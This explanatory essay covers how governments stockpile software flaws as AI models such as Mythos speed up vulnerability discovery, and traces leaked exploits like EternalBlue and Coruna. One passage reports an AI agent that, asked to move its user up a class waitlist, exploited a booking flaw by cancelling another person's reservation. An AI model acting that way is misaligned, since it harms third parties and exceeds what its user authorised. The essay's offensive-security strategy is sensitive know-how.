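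In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a somewhat milder version from current and former officials, who said the NSA was testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed senior official thought taking the model away would have been "unilateral disarmament". The accounts agree that the agency wanted Mythos for attack as well as defence, but they don't establish that the agency had used a flaw found by Mythos to break into anything.

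Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. An official later confirmed to the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in highly secure US systems within hours during a test, but added that this did not mean the model had exploited them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Another official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a network so that its owner can strengthen it.

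Even a defensive test can find flaws that are useful for attacks, though. If a classified network runs commercial software, a flaw found there may exist in every other copy, including a rival's. The agency then has to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret. The US government has a formal procedure for this decision, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

No public source shows how many flaws the NSA or any other agency has found with AI, or how many it holds. The evidence is only about access to a model, so inferring a large stockpile from it is a guess, though it may be correct.

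In June the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both models down. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, although one of its sources thought the agency might still have access to earlier versions under older arrangements. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including some agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls four days later.

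An agency that loses access to its model can no longer search with it, but it keeps the flaws and exploits it has already found. So an agency that rents its model from a company has a reason to build a stockpile while it can, even if the ability to search is more valuable in the long run. An agency running its own copy of a model would have less reason, because no company or government can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Nextgov noted that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show cyber skills similar to those of the big US developers' models.

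Developers have their new models first, but the US government may also get them early. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give it some frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The stated purpose is to check for national security risks. But Carlini's small team found its first thousands of flaws in about a month, so 30 days would be long enough to begin a stockpile before most defenders could search with the same model.

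### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government agencies that deal with cybersecurity announced that American AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They did not name the companies or the algorithms.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the standards intended to replace today's encryption. The attack would require a quantum computer. Many readers wondered whether the agencies were referring to it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the next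 day that they were not. He said the discovery was new, valid and related to other algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether exploiting the weakness would take a quantum computer. Britain had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

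Whitehouse spoke of one discovery, while the Americans spoke of several, so it isn't clear whether the companies found the same weakness or different ones. If two companies found the same weakness within a few months of each other, a third could probably find it too.

A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm differs from an ordinary software vulnerability because it exposes every program that uses the algorithm, including those whose programmers made no mistakes. A cryptographic algorithm is a mathematical procedure for scrambling or signing data, and its designers usually publish it so that programs from different makers can communicate. An ordinary vulnerability might be a mistake in one browser's encryption code, which the browser's maker can patch and which doesn't affect other browsers.

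Repair is correspondingly harder because no single maker can issue a patch. The owners of all these systems have to replace the algorithm, and neither end of a connection can switch alone because both must use the same one. Some devices have the old algorithm built into their hardware. No repair can protect messages that somebody has already copied. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it once they can.

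These properties make an algorithmic weakness more attractive to a spy than most exploits. Someone who can decrypt copied traffic doesn't have to break into the target's computer, so they leave nothing there for a defender to find. A weakness in a signature algorithm could be even more useful because it might let an attacker forge a software update, although a victim can discover a forged update. How much of this applies to the December discoveries depends on what they are. A method that needs a large quantum computer, or a month of computing per message, would be much less useful than one that runs on an ordinary server.

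The NSA's advice gives only faint clues. The agency told the operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers). It also told them to find and remove several methods that the government had never approved for those networks, some of which are common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. It does not describe any of these methods as broken. For systems that can't yet change, it suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. An agency with a secret to protect would be careful about what its advice gave away, so this suggestion is only weak evidence that large RSA keys are safe from the new discoveries.

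According to the official account, a government agency responsible for defence is withholding the details so that attackers can't use them before the weakness is fixed. The companies told the agency, which told at least one ally and urged users to move to safer algorithms. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness and thought it would remain "the domain of national security". About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and most ordinary users will get it through reputable online services and automatic updates.

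The move to post-quantum cryptography will take years, far longer than the 135-day limit Anthropic sets for an ordinary flaw. A US order from June requires the most important government systems to switch by 2030 or 2031, depending on the function, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. Britain's highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030.

The secret would become a stockpile if the NSA, or one of the companies, kept the details in order to use them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the NSA is keeping them for that purpose or to protect systems that have not yet moved to safer algorithms. It could move American networks while reading the traffic of foreigners who had not yet moved, and its public advice would look much the same as it does now. Nothing public shows that it is doing this. Better evidence would be whether the agencies tell foreign makers and cryptographic standards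 bodies what the weakness is, and whether they publish it once the important systems have changed over. After 2035, protecting slow migrators will no longer be much of a reason to keep it secret.

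## How long a held flaw stays secret

Outsiders can only guess how long the December discoveries will stay secret. Researchers have tried to measure how long ordinary software flaws stay secret. Most of the figures in the debate still come from two 2017 studies, which predate AI search and report rediscovery rates that differ by a factor of two to four.

### Two studies from before AI search

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research institute RAND, uses data from a working stockpile, which outsiders almost never get. The data came from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits, many of them for governments. It covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 but leaves out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each underlying flaw, searching the web, mailing lists and vulnerability databases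 to learn whether other people had found it. They counted a flaw as dead once an outsider had published it, even if the outsider took it for a harmless bug.

Over half of the flaws were still publicly unknown in March 2016. Their average life expectancy after discovery was 6.9 years, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In the median year, outsiders found and published 5.76% of the flaws on hand. Over 90 days the share was under 1%, and over the whole 14 years it was 40%.

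The 5.7% doesn't fit well with the life expectancy, though CyberScoop took it as a sign that such collisions are very unlikely. If a stockpile lost 5.7% of its flaws every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. An average of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13.5% a year under the constant-rate model that Ablon and Bogart used to estimate it, so a planner who relied on the 5.7% alone would probably be too optimistic. Part of the explanation is probably that the 5.7% is a median. The yearly figures varied so much that their standard deviation was larger than the median, and a few years with heavy losses could shorten the average life without changing the median. The life expectancy also covers only the 127 exploits with complete dates.

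The usable lives may have been shorter still. Some flaws disappeared from the latest version of a program when its programmers rewrote the code without noticing the vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart call these flaws "quasi-alive" because the exploits still work on older versions, but they would be useless against a target that updates promptly. A search of about half an hour could also have missed some publications. Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

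The study also couldn't count secret rediscoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry less about flaws becoming public than about a rival agency finding the same flaw and saying nothing. That kind of rediscovery wouldn't end the flaw's shelf life, because both agencies can keep using it until somebody tells the maker or notices an attack. But the first holder can't know that a rival has it too.

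In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied defenders instead. They collected more than 2,600 flaws from the records of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how many had been reported by two different parties. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

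People still quote higher numbers from the first version of that paper, which came out in July 2017. It covered more than 4,300 flaws and, as Naked Security reported, estimated that 15% to 20% are rediscovered within a year. Herr and colleagues also combined their rates with an estimate of the NSA's holdings and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the NSA held might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use. In *What You See Is What You Get*, published later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes. The October revision removed duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically, along with repeat reports from the same person, and dropped the NSA estimate.

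Even the revised rates are well above 5.7%, probably because the two groups of searchers behaved differently. RAND's exploits came from specialists looking for flaws that governments could use. Ablon and Bogart suggest that these specialists look for different flaws than public researchers do and use different methods, so the two groups rarely find the same ones. Many of the people reporting flaws to Google or Mozilla, by contrast, are competing for rewards on the same popular programs.

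The studies also measured different periods. People normally stop reporting a flaw once the software's maker has fixed and announced it, which leaves little time for a second report. A stockpiled flaw can be rediscovered for as long as the holder keeps it. Herr and colleagues' rates may therefore be too low for a stockpile, even though their searchers were more likely to find the same flaws. Their revised figures also give the share of all flaws that were rediscovered, not the share lost each year, so any comparison with RAND's 5.7% is rough.

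Other evidence from the period falls in the same range. Herr and colleagues cite a 2005 paper in which Andy Ozment found that Microsoft had credited more than one finder for just under 8% of flaws. They also note that somebody else had already found one of five serious flaws in a leaked set of NSA exploits, but they warn against reading much into so small a sample. Before AI, then, a holder could reasonably have expected to lose between 5% and 20% of its flaws a year.

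### What a yearly loss does to a stockpile

If a holder has N flaws and loses a fraction p of them each year, N(1−p)^t remain after t years. The half-life is the time it takes to lose half of them. An exploit chain is more fragile than a single flaw because patching any one of its flaws can break it. A chain that needs four flaws has a (1−p)^4 chance of surviving a year.

| Yearly loss (p) | Half-life | Flaws left of 100 after three years | Chance that a chain of four survives a year |
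|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 12 years | 84 | 0.79 |
| 13.5% | 5 years | 65 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 3 years | 51 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 5 months | 1 | 0.002 |

The first two rows use RAND's median and the rate implied by its life expectancy, and the 20% row is close to the Android figure. Nobody has measured an 80% loss, but a holder might lose roughly that share in the year that a program's maker first searched it with Mythos Preview. This assumes that Chauvin is right that this model and earlier tools found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they covered, and that the maker repaired every flaw they found.

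If 20% of flaws are lost in a year, a chain of four flaws has a 41% chance of surviving that year. Holding two interchangeable flaws for each link raises the chance to 85%, which fits Ablon and Bogart's advice that a few backups may be enough. If 80% are lost, the same spares would give the chain less than a 2% chance. The holder would need ten flaws for every link to reach about 63%, and few holders could find ten interchangeable ways past the same layer of defence.

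Some flaws are more likely to be exposed than others, though the formula assumes equal risk. In RAND's data, the flaws that died often did so within a year, and the survivors were presumably harder to find, so a holder's oldest flaws may be its safest. But the holder can't easily tell in advance which flaws will last. Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, operating systems, and programs with public and private source code, and found nothing that reliably predicted a long life, although with a sample of 127 they could easily have missed a real difference.

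The calculation for spares also assumes that losses are independent. That was more plausible when human researchers found flaws one at a time. A software maker that searches its whole program with a new model may find the flaws behind a holder's best exploit and both backups in the same week.

### Sparse and dense search

In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) ask whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but achieves almost nothing if it has 6,000. Dense flaws help a stockpiler, because two searchers will seldom find the same one and replacements are always available. Dense flaws would explain the low rediscovery rates RAND found, but Ablon and Bogart point out that flaws that are few and very hard to find would explain them too.

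According to Chauvin, for most of the history of software, attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the code, rarely the same part, so nearly every flaw attackers found stayed secret. AI could let both sides search almost all of it. Chauvin argues that, in the limit, defenders will find every flaw and attackers will have no zero-days left.

A simple model shows how close to that limit the defenders would have to get. Suppose the programs that matter contain N flaws, a holder finds a fraction a of them, and the defenders independently find and fix a fraction d. The holder is left with N·a·(1−d) unfixed flaws.

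If there are 1,000 flaws and the holder and the defenders each find 5% of them, the holder finds 50 and keeps about 48 after the defenders' fixes. If AI raises both shares to 80%, the holder finds 800 and keeps 160. Its stockpile more than triples, even though the defenders fix four-fifths of what it found. A holder that finds 80% of the flaws ends up with fewer than it kept at 5% only if the defenders find and fix more than 94% of them.

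Still, the larger stockpile would be harder to plan with. In the sparse case the holder can count on nearly every flaw it has, but in the dense case it starts with 800 and doesn't know which 160 will last. An operation that depends on one particular flaw will therefore probably fail unless it happens soon. The holder does better if it has many targets and can use whichever flaws still work.

The share d also counts only flaws that defenders have fixed. If defenders found 80% of the flaws but had fixed half of those, d would be 40% and the holder would keep 480 flaws. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

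The defenders would do best if both sides tended to find the same flaws, but the model excludes this possibility by assuming that they search independently. Chauvin thinks an attacker and a defender who reviewed the same code with the same AI model would probably get quite similar results. If so, defenders who found only 80% of all flaws might still fix 95% of the holder's 800, leaving the holder with 40. The flaws that one side misses are also likely to be hard to find, so the other side would probably miss them too.

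Attackers can try to avoid this overlap. Fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash, gives similar results to anyone who sets it up the same way, so attackers look in the parts of a program they know nobody fuzzes. A stockpiler with an AI model could do something similar by choosing neglected programs or adding expert knowledge that defenders lack. It is hard to say how well this would work, because nobody has published a good measurement of how much two AI searches of the same large program overlap.

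### A holder with a better model

A holder whose model is better than the defenders' can keep flaws secret without searching in odd places. Suppose any good model can find 900 of the 1,000 flaws, but only the holder's model can find the other 100. If the holder found 80% of those 100, it would still have 80 flaws after the defenders fixed all 900, more than in the sparse case. The defenders' searches would then find nothing more, so they would have no sign that any flaws remained.

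Such an advantage lasts only until the defenders get a comparable model. Microsoft faced the same time limit as a defender in May 2026. According to ProPublica, its engineers assumed the rest of the world would catch up by 31 May, which left them about two weeks to find and fix as many flaws as they could with Mythos Preview. One engineer reasoned that if the model came out on 1 June, adversaries would have Microsoft's bugs on 2 June.

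If a comparable model were released, flaws that had looked safe from discovery for years would become easy for defenders to find, all at about the same time. A constant yearly rate would not describe these losses well. How long an AI-found flaw stays secret may depend less on any average rate than on how soon the next strong model becomes available and who can use it.

A holder could still maintain a stockpile by keeping its model ahead of the ones defenders use. If its model found ten flaws a month that no other model could yet find, and defenders found and fixed each one seven months later, it would have about 70 usable flaws at any time. With a 14-month lead, it would have about 140. Seven months is roughly Mythos Preview's estimated lead in writing exploits, but its lead in finding flaws is less certain.

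Ten new flaws a month may be hard to sustain, though. The first search with a much better model covers decades of old code, while later searches can find only the flaws it missed and those in code written since. If Chauvin is right that no future model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did, whoever held the best model in early 2026 had an opportunity that won't fully recur. Anthropic used that opportunity mainly for defence, through Project Glasswing. A government that wanted the same opportunity would need its own model or a developer willing to keep its best model from software makers.

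### Whether the flaws will run out

In August 2026 Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor, argued that governments may soon have far fewer flaws to stockpile. Encryption often prevents police and intelligence agencies from reading a suspect's messages, so they have come to rely on tools that break into the phone or computer itself. According to Ofonagoro's summary of the argument in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026), those tools need exploitable bugs, and technology companies can now use AI to search for the bugs continuously and patch them first. Green expected major programs to run out of remotely exploitable bugs over about the next two years. He feared that governments would then demand backdoors, which are ways in that the maker deliberately builds for them.

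In the model's terms, Green thinks d will approach 100% for the software that agencies care about most. This is more plausible for phones and browsers than for software in general, because a few wealthy companies control them, can afford to search them continuously and can send updates to most users automatically. Mozilla took a large step in this direction when it fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) notes that those flaws will never be available to attackers again, and predicts that finding and fixing flaws automatically will become a normal part of writing software.

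Prossimo, a project that promotes safer programming languages, suggests that AI might remove as many as 95% of the vulnerabilities in some programs. Even if defenders removed 95% of the 1,000 flaws in the model, a holder that had found 80% of them independently of the defenders would keep 40 zero-days, only slightly fewer than the 48 it had when hardly anyone was searching. The real number would probably be lower because the last 5% would be hard for everyone to find, including the holder.

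One reply to Green is that public figures can't show how many flaws remain. When defenders stop finding flaws in a program, it may be clean, or they may have reached the limit of their tools. Prossimo similarly says a project might get to zero vulnerabilities and have no way of knowing it. A flaw that someone finds and keeps secret doesn't appear in any count, but other people searching the same code may still find it.

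A second reply is that new code brings new flaws. Aitel and Geer report that AI was already writing 25% of Google's new code at the end of 2024. More code gives programmers and their AI tools more chances to make mistakes, and even a security patch can introduce a vulnerability. The number of flaws in a program at any moment depends on how fast new ones arrive and how long each one lasts. If AI doubles the rate at which flaws arrive and halves the time before somebody fixes them, the number stays the same. Chauvin expects defenders to win eventually by searching code before they release it, so that most flaws never reach users. For a stockpiler, that would be worse than faster patching, because those flaws would never be usable. Operating systems should benefit sooner than most programs, because their makers change the core code slowly and check it carefully.

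Green's argument is weakest for old equipment. Many industrial and household devices rarely receive updates, and some cannot receive them. Others run software that its developers have abandoned. Upgrades are costly and can break things, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw in software that nobody maintains "immortal", because it will stay as long as the machine does. A state that wants to hack a rival's power stations might find such flaws more useful than any flaw in a current browser.

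AI may be worse at finding flaws in specialised software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects and the Linux kernel. By the same reasoning, Mythos Preview is probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and specialised banking software. This handicaps both attackers and defenders, but a state that employs people who know a particular control system could make up for some of this weakness, while the maker of an old controller may have no team looking for flaws in it.

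Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that recognising some flaws also requires knowing what people want from a program. For example, a model has to know a hospital's rules to recognise that a clerk shouldn't be able to open a certain record. This is harder in large services, which combine programs from organisations that don't show one another their code, so nobody can check the whole system. Attackers also have trouble seeing the whole system, but they need to find only one flaw in it.

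The replies suggest that stockpiles are unlikely to disappear, but much of Green's argument still holds. He was writing about major programs, and flaws in old controllers and badly written new applications are little help to an agency that needs to open a recent phone.

### More searchers and slow repairs

Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August 2026. If each held flaw's risk of exposure also doubled, RAND's estimate of 5.7% a year would rise to about 11%, and the half-life of a stockpile would fall from 12 years to six. This calculation is crude because much of the increase came from a few vendors' products, and a holder might have no flaws in those products.

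Flaws could be lost much faster in a program that somebody is searching intensively. Governments and companies use Microsoft's SharePoint to share documents. In April alone, Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in it, according to a company slide described in a ProPublica story that Techdirt reprinted. An agency that relied on two or three SharePoint flaws in March would have had good reason to worry by May. The flaws might still have worked, though, because the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them.

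People who aren't looking for vulnerabilities can now find them through their AI agents. In August 2026, Schneier on Security described a gym-goer named Andrew who was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third. The flaw was easy to find and had no strategic value. But nobody had set out to find it, and accidental discoveries like this make rediscovery harder to predict from the number of professionals searching for flaws.

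Developers can try to stop malicious users from searching in this way, but only on models they control. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* says that government and criminal hackers are already using AI in attacks, and that monitoring by AI companies will matter less as more people run capable models on their own machines. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* claims that groups of small open models working together are already as good as the frontier developers' models. That is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's measured lead in writing exploits, but it may be closer to the truth for finding flaws. The Next Web reports that Cisco has been using small open-weight models to hunt for bugs.

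As these tools spread, their effect on a stockpile depends on who uses them. If Cisco finds a held flaw in its own product, it will patch it and the holder will lose it. If a criminal finds the flaw, the holder can keep using it until the criminal's attacks are noticed, which may be soon because criminals tend to attack many victims. A second intelligence agency might keep it quiet for years. Wider access to AI should therefore shorten shelf lives most in software whose makers search for flaws themselves, or whose users would notice an attack.

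So far, there is little sign that attackers have exploited the flaws that defenders publish. A VulnCheck analysis covered in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* found that flaws discovered by AI were no more or less likely to be exploited than others in the first half of 2026. That may change as writing exploits gets easier. Chauvin counts about 4,000 flaws rated critical in 2025, but only about 240 additions that year to the US catalogue of flaws known to be under attack. He thinks the gap exists mainly because attackers didn't have time to write exploits for the rest.

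Defenders are also short of time. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Rob Joyce, President Trump's top cyber adviser in his first term, rejected the idea that AI would let defenders find and patch everything first, because "we suck at patching". He thinks large technology companies may manage it, but that others run much of the world's technology. Chauvin describes organisations with backlogs of tens of thousands of unfixed vulnerabilities, counting each affected machine or program separately. In *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*, Miller (2026) reports a warning that the next several years will be "rocky".

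Slow patching gives a holder some extra time after a flaw becomes public. In 2025, organisations took a median of about six weeks to fix flaws already under attack, which would add substantially to a half-life of five months. The extra time would not help against a target that patches promptly, and the holder would be competing with other attackers, because a patch shows them where the flaw was. Aitel and Geer expect AI to make finding a flaw from its patch so easy that every security patch will in effect be a public disclosure, including those that makers used to release quietly in the hope that nobody would notice.

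## How secret exploits escape their holders

A holder can also lose exclusive control of a flaw that nobody has rediscovered. Someone may steal the exploit, an insider may sell it, or a target may catch it in use and work out how it functions. Others usually rediscover flaws one at a time, but a thief can copy the whole stockpile at once, including the spares. Because the holder still has the originals, it may keep relying on an exploit for years without knowing that a rival has it too.

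### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for some versions of Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years, according to former employees quoted in a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One of them called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Early versions often crashed the target's computer, so the agency's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One former employee said that if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it on the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

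In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. The tools belonged to the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a hacking team widely believed to be part of the NSA. The Obama administration judged that the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value and decided that the NSA should alert the affected companies. The agency eventually told Microsoft about the flaw that the EternalBlue exploit used, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. On 14 April (CERT-EU, 2019), the Shadow Brokers published more tools, including EternalBlue.

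Attackers released WannaCry four weeks later, on 12 May. It combined EternalBlue with code that spread the program from one machine to the next, encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom for them. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine, and disrupted British hospitals, Brazilian tax offices and the Russian interior ministry. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) estimates the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts it in the billions.

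NotPetya followed on 27 June, spreading from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company to some of the world's largest businesses. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, according to a list of losses carried by Zinio. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx $400 million, the construction company Saint-Gobain $384 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. The six companies on the list lost about $2.3 billion in total, so victims not on the list account for most of the White House figure. Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too, as Fortune (2018) reported.

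The leak did not cause all of this damage. NotPetya could also spread inside a network in other ways, and the attackers might have succeeded without EternalBlue. WannaCry depended on it much more directly.

### Why the patch did not prevent the damage

Microsoft released a patch about two months before WannaCry appeared and more than three months before NotPetya, but many computer owners had not installed it. Slow patching was still common in 2025.

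Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA and Microsoft had done their part, but that no senior official had warned the public how serious the flaw was. The Shadow Brokers had also published finished exploits that even a novice could use, whereas a description of the flaw alone would have taken time and talent to turn into a tool.

NotPetya could also infect patched computers. It collected passwords from the memory of each infected machine and used them to log in to others, so a single unpatched computer could be enough to infect a whole network.

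The patch still did a lot of good. WannaCry mostly spared the United States, and the damage would probably have been far worse if the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue before Microsoft had a patch. But the NSA could warn Microsoft only because it knew about the theft. The Shadow Brokers had advertised what they had, whereas a foreign intelligence agency that had copied the same tools would have kept quiet.

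It was not clear how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Former officials said the tools were identical to ones taken by Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had allegedly copied nearly all of the agency's hacking tools. The FBI arrested him in August 2016. He faced charges of stealing government property and retaining classified information, but those charges do not show that he gave the tools to anyone.

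Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison fits the danger to others but not the effect on the owner. An army that loses a missile has one fewer and can discover the loss by counting. The NSA could have kept using EternalBlue after the theft, although its targets might by then have known what to look for.

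### An executive who sold exploits

Peter Williams used his access as an executive at Trenchant to steal at least eight exploit components over three years. Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, writes exploits for the United States and its close allies. Williams, who had previously worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA, sold the components to a Russian broker that publicly offers such tools to customers including the Russian government. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025. A US judge sentenced him in February 2026 to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

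Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. According to the journalist Kim Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, Williams got around this by copying the code to a portable hard drive and moving it to his own computer. He then removed anything that pointed to him or the company and sent the code to the broker, Operation Zero, under the name "John Taylor".

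Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022. Trenchant learned only in October 2024 that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, and it started an internal inquiry. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the employee who ran the inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In June 2025, knowing that the FBI was investigating, Williams sold another exploit for $500,000, and he met with FBI agents days later.

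His contracts promised him more than $4 million. By his estimate, losing two of the tools cost Trenchant about $35 million. A court later ordered him to pay his former employer and its parent company $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zetter's follow-up, *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. His job paid him over $2.25 million while he was selling the tools, so good pay was evidently not enough to keep him loyal. A government that badly wanted an exploit could afford to offer an insider much more than Operation Zero did.

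Operation Zero generally paid part of the contract price once it had confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. One contract also included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. When the software's maker changes something, it can break an exploit, even by accident. An insider can supply a repaired version, but a thief who has only the files has to repair the exploit or find someone who can.

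Williams had no control over where the tools went next. The US Treasury says Operation Zero resold some of them to at least one unauthorised user, and Williams found that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold. His lawyer argued that he had chosen the tools he thought least likely to cause harm, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that they would reach a foreign government. Even if this is true, his choice would have protected nobody once the buyer started reselling.

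### The Coruna kit

The best evidence that exploits pass between groups comes from a kit for breaking into iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits in five complete chains that together cover iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. A victim only has to visit a website that contains the code.

Google saw three groups use the kit during 2025. In February it captured parts of an exploit chain from a customer of an unnamed surveillance company. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same code on Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in a particular place. By year's end a criminal group operating from China had put the complete kit on a very large number of fake financial websites, where it attacked visitors from any country and searched their phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

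Google does not know how the kit got from one group to another, but suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits. Google may not have noticed the groups in the order they acquired the kit.

There is some evidence that the Coruna kit came from the United States. Its code contains extensive notes in native-level English. Rocky Cole, a cofounder of the phone security company iVerify, called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) concluded that the kit was an updated version of a framework used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Russian officials had blamed on the NSA.

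Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. In *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, Schneier (2026) relays speculation that a Trenchant employee sold it to the Russian government. This is plausible, because Williams was selling Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker in the right years. But court records don't identify which tools he sold, and according to Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*, nobody has established how Coruna leaked.

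Apple had patched all the flaws by the time Google saw Coruna in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Apple had fixed one of the flaws that Google caught in February 2025 more than a year earlier, in January 2024. The kit was therefore useless against an up-to-date iPhone, and whoever built it may already have replaced it. Thieves willing to steal cryptocurrency from anyone had less need of new exploits, because many people have old phones.

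A patch removes the flaw, but attackers keep whatever else they learned from the exploit. Coruna's most advanced parts use unpublished techniques for bypassing the iPhone's defences, and Google warns that groups with these techniques can adapt them to newly found flaws. The kit seems well suited to this. It has five exploits for its first step, each for a different range of software versions, so its developers had evidently replaced that step several times as Apple updated the phone.

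### Exploits that targets captured

To use an exploit, an attacker normally has to send it to a machine that somebody else may be watching. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a Chinese espionage group that probably learned from the NSA by watching such an attack. On 31 March 2016, the group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program for keeping access to a hacked computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers did not publish DoublePulsar until more than a year later.

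Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got DoublePulsar. It considered the best-supported explanation to be that the group had rebuilt the tool from captured network traffic, possibly after watching an Equation Group attack. Buckeye's version appeared to be newer than the leaked one. The group also never used the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, which someone who had stolen the whole collection would probably have had.

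The exploit that installed DoublePulsar needed two Windows flaws, both zero-days at the time. The Equation Group's leaked tools used one, but Buckeye had to contribute the other, which Microsoft patched only in March 2019. A less skilled target might have captured the same traffic and been unable to use it.

Itkin and Cohen, of the security company Check Point, have stronger evidence about a different Chinese group, APT31. They studied an exploit they call Jian, which gives an attacker who is already on a Windows computer full control of it. Jian collected many details about the computer's version of Windows but used only three, as if its developers had copied part of a larger toolkit. The researchers searched for other programs with the same distinctive table of settings and found two Equation Group files from 2013 in the Shadow Brokers leak.

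APT31 made its copy in 2014 and used the exploit from at least 2015 until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. Itkin and Cohen concluded that the group had obtained the original files, not just traces of an attack. Check Point's *Jian* suggests that APT31 captured the files during an Equation Group operation against a Chinese target or on a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring, or took them from the Equation Group's own infrastructure.

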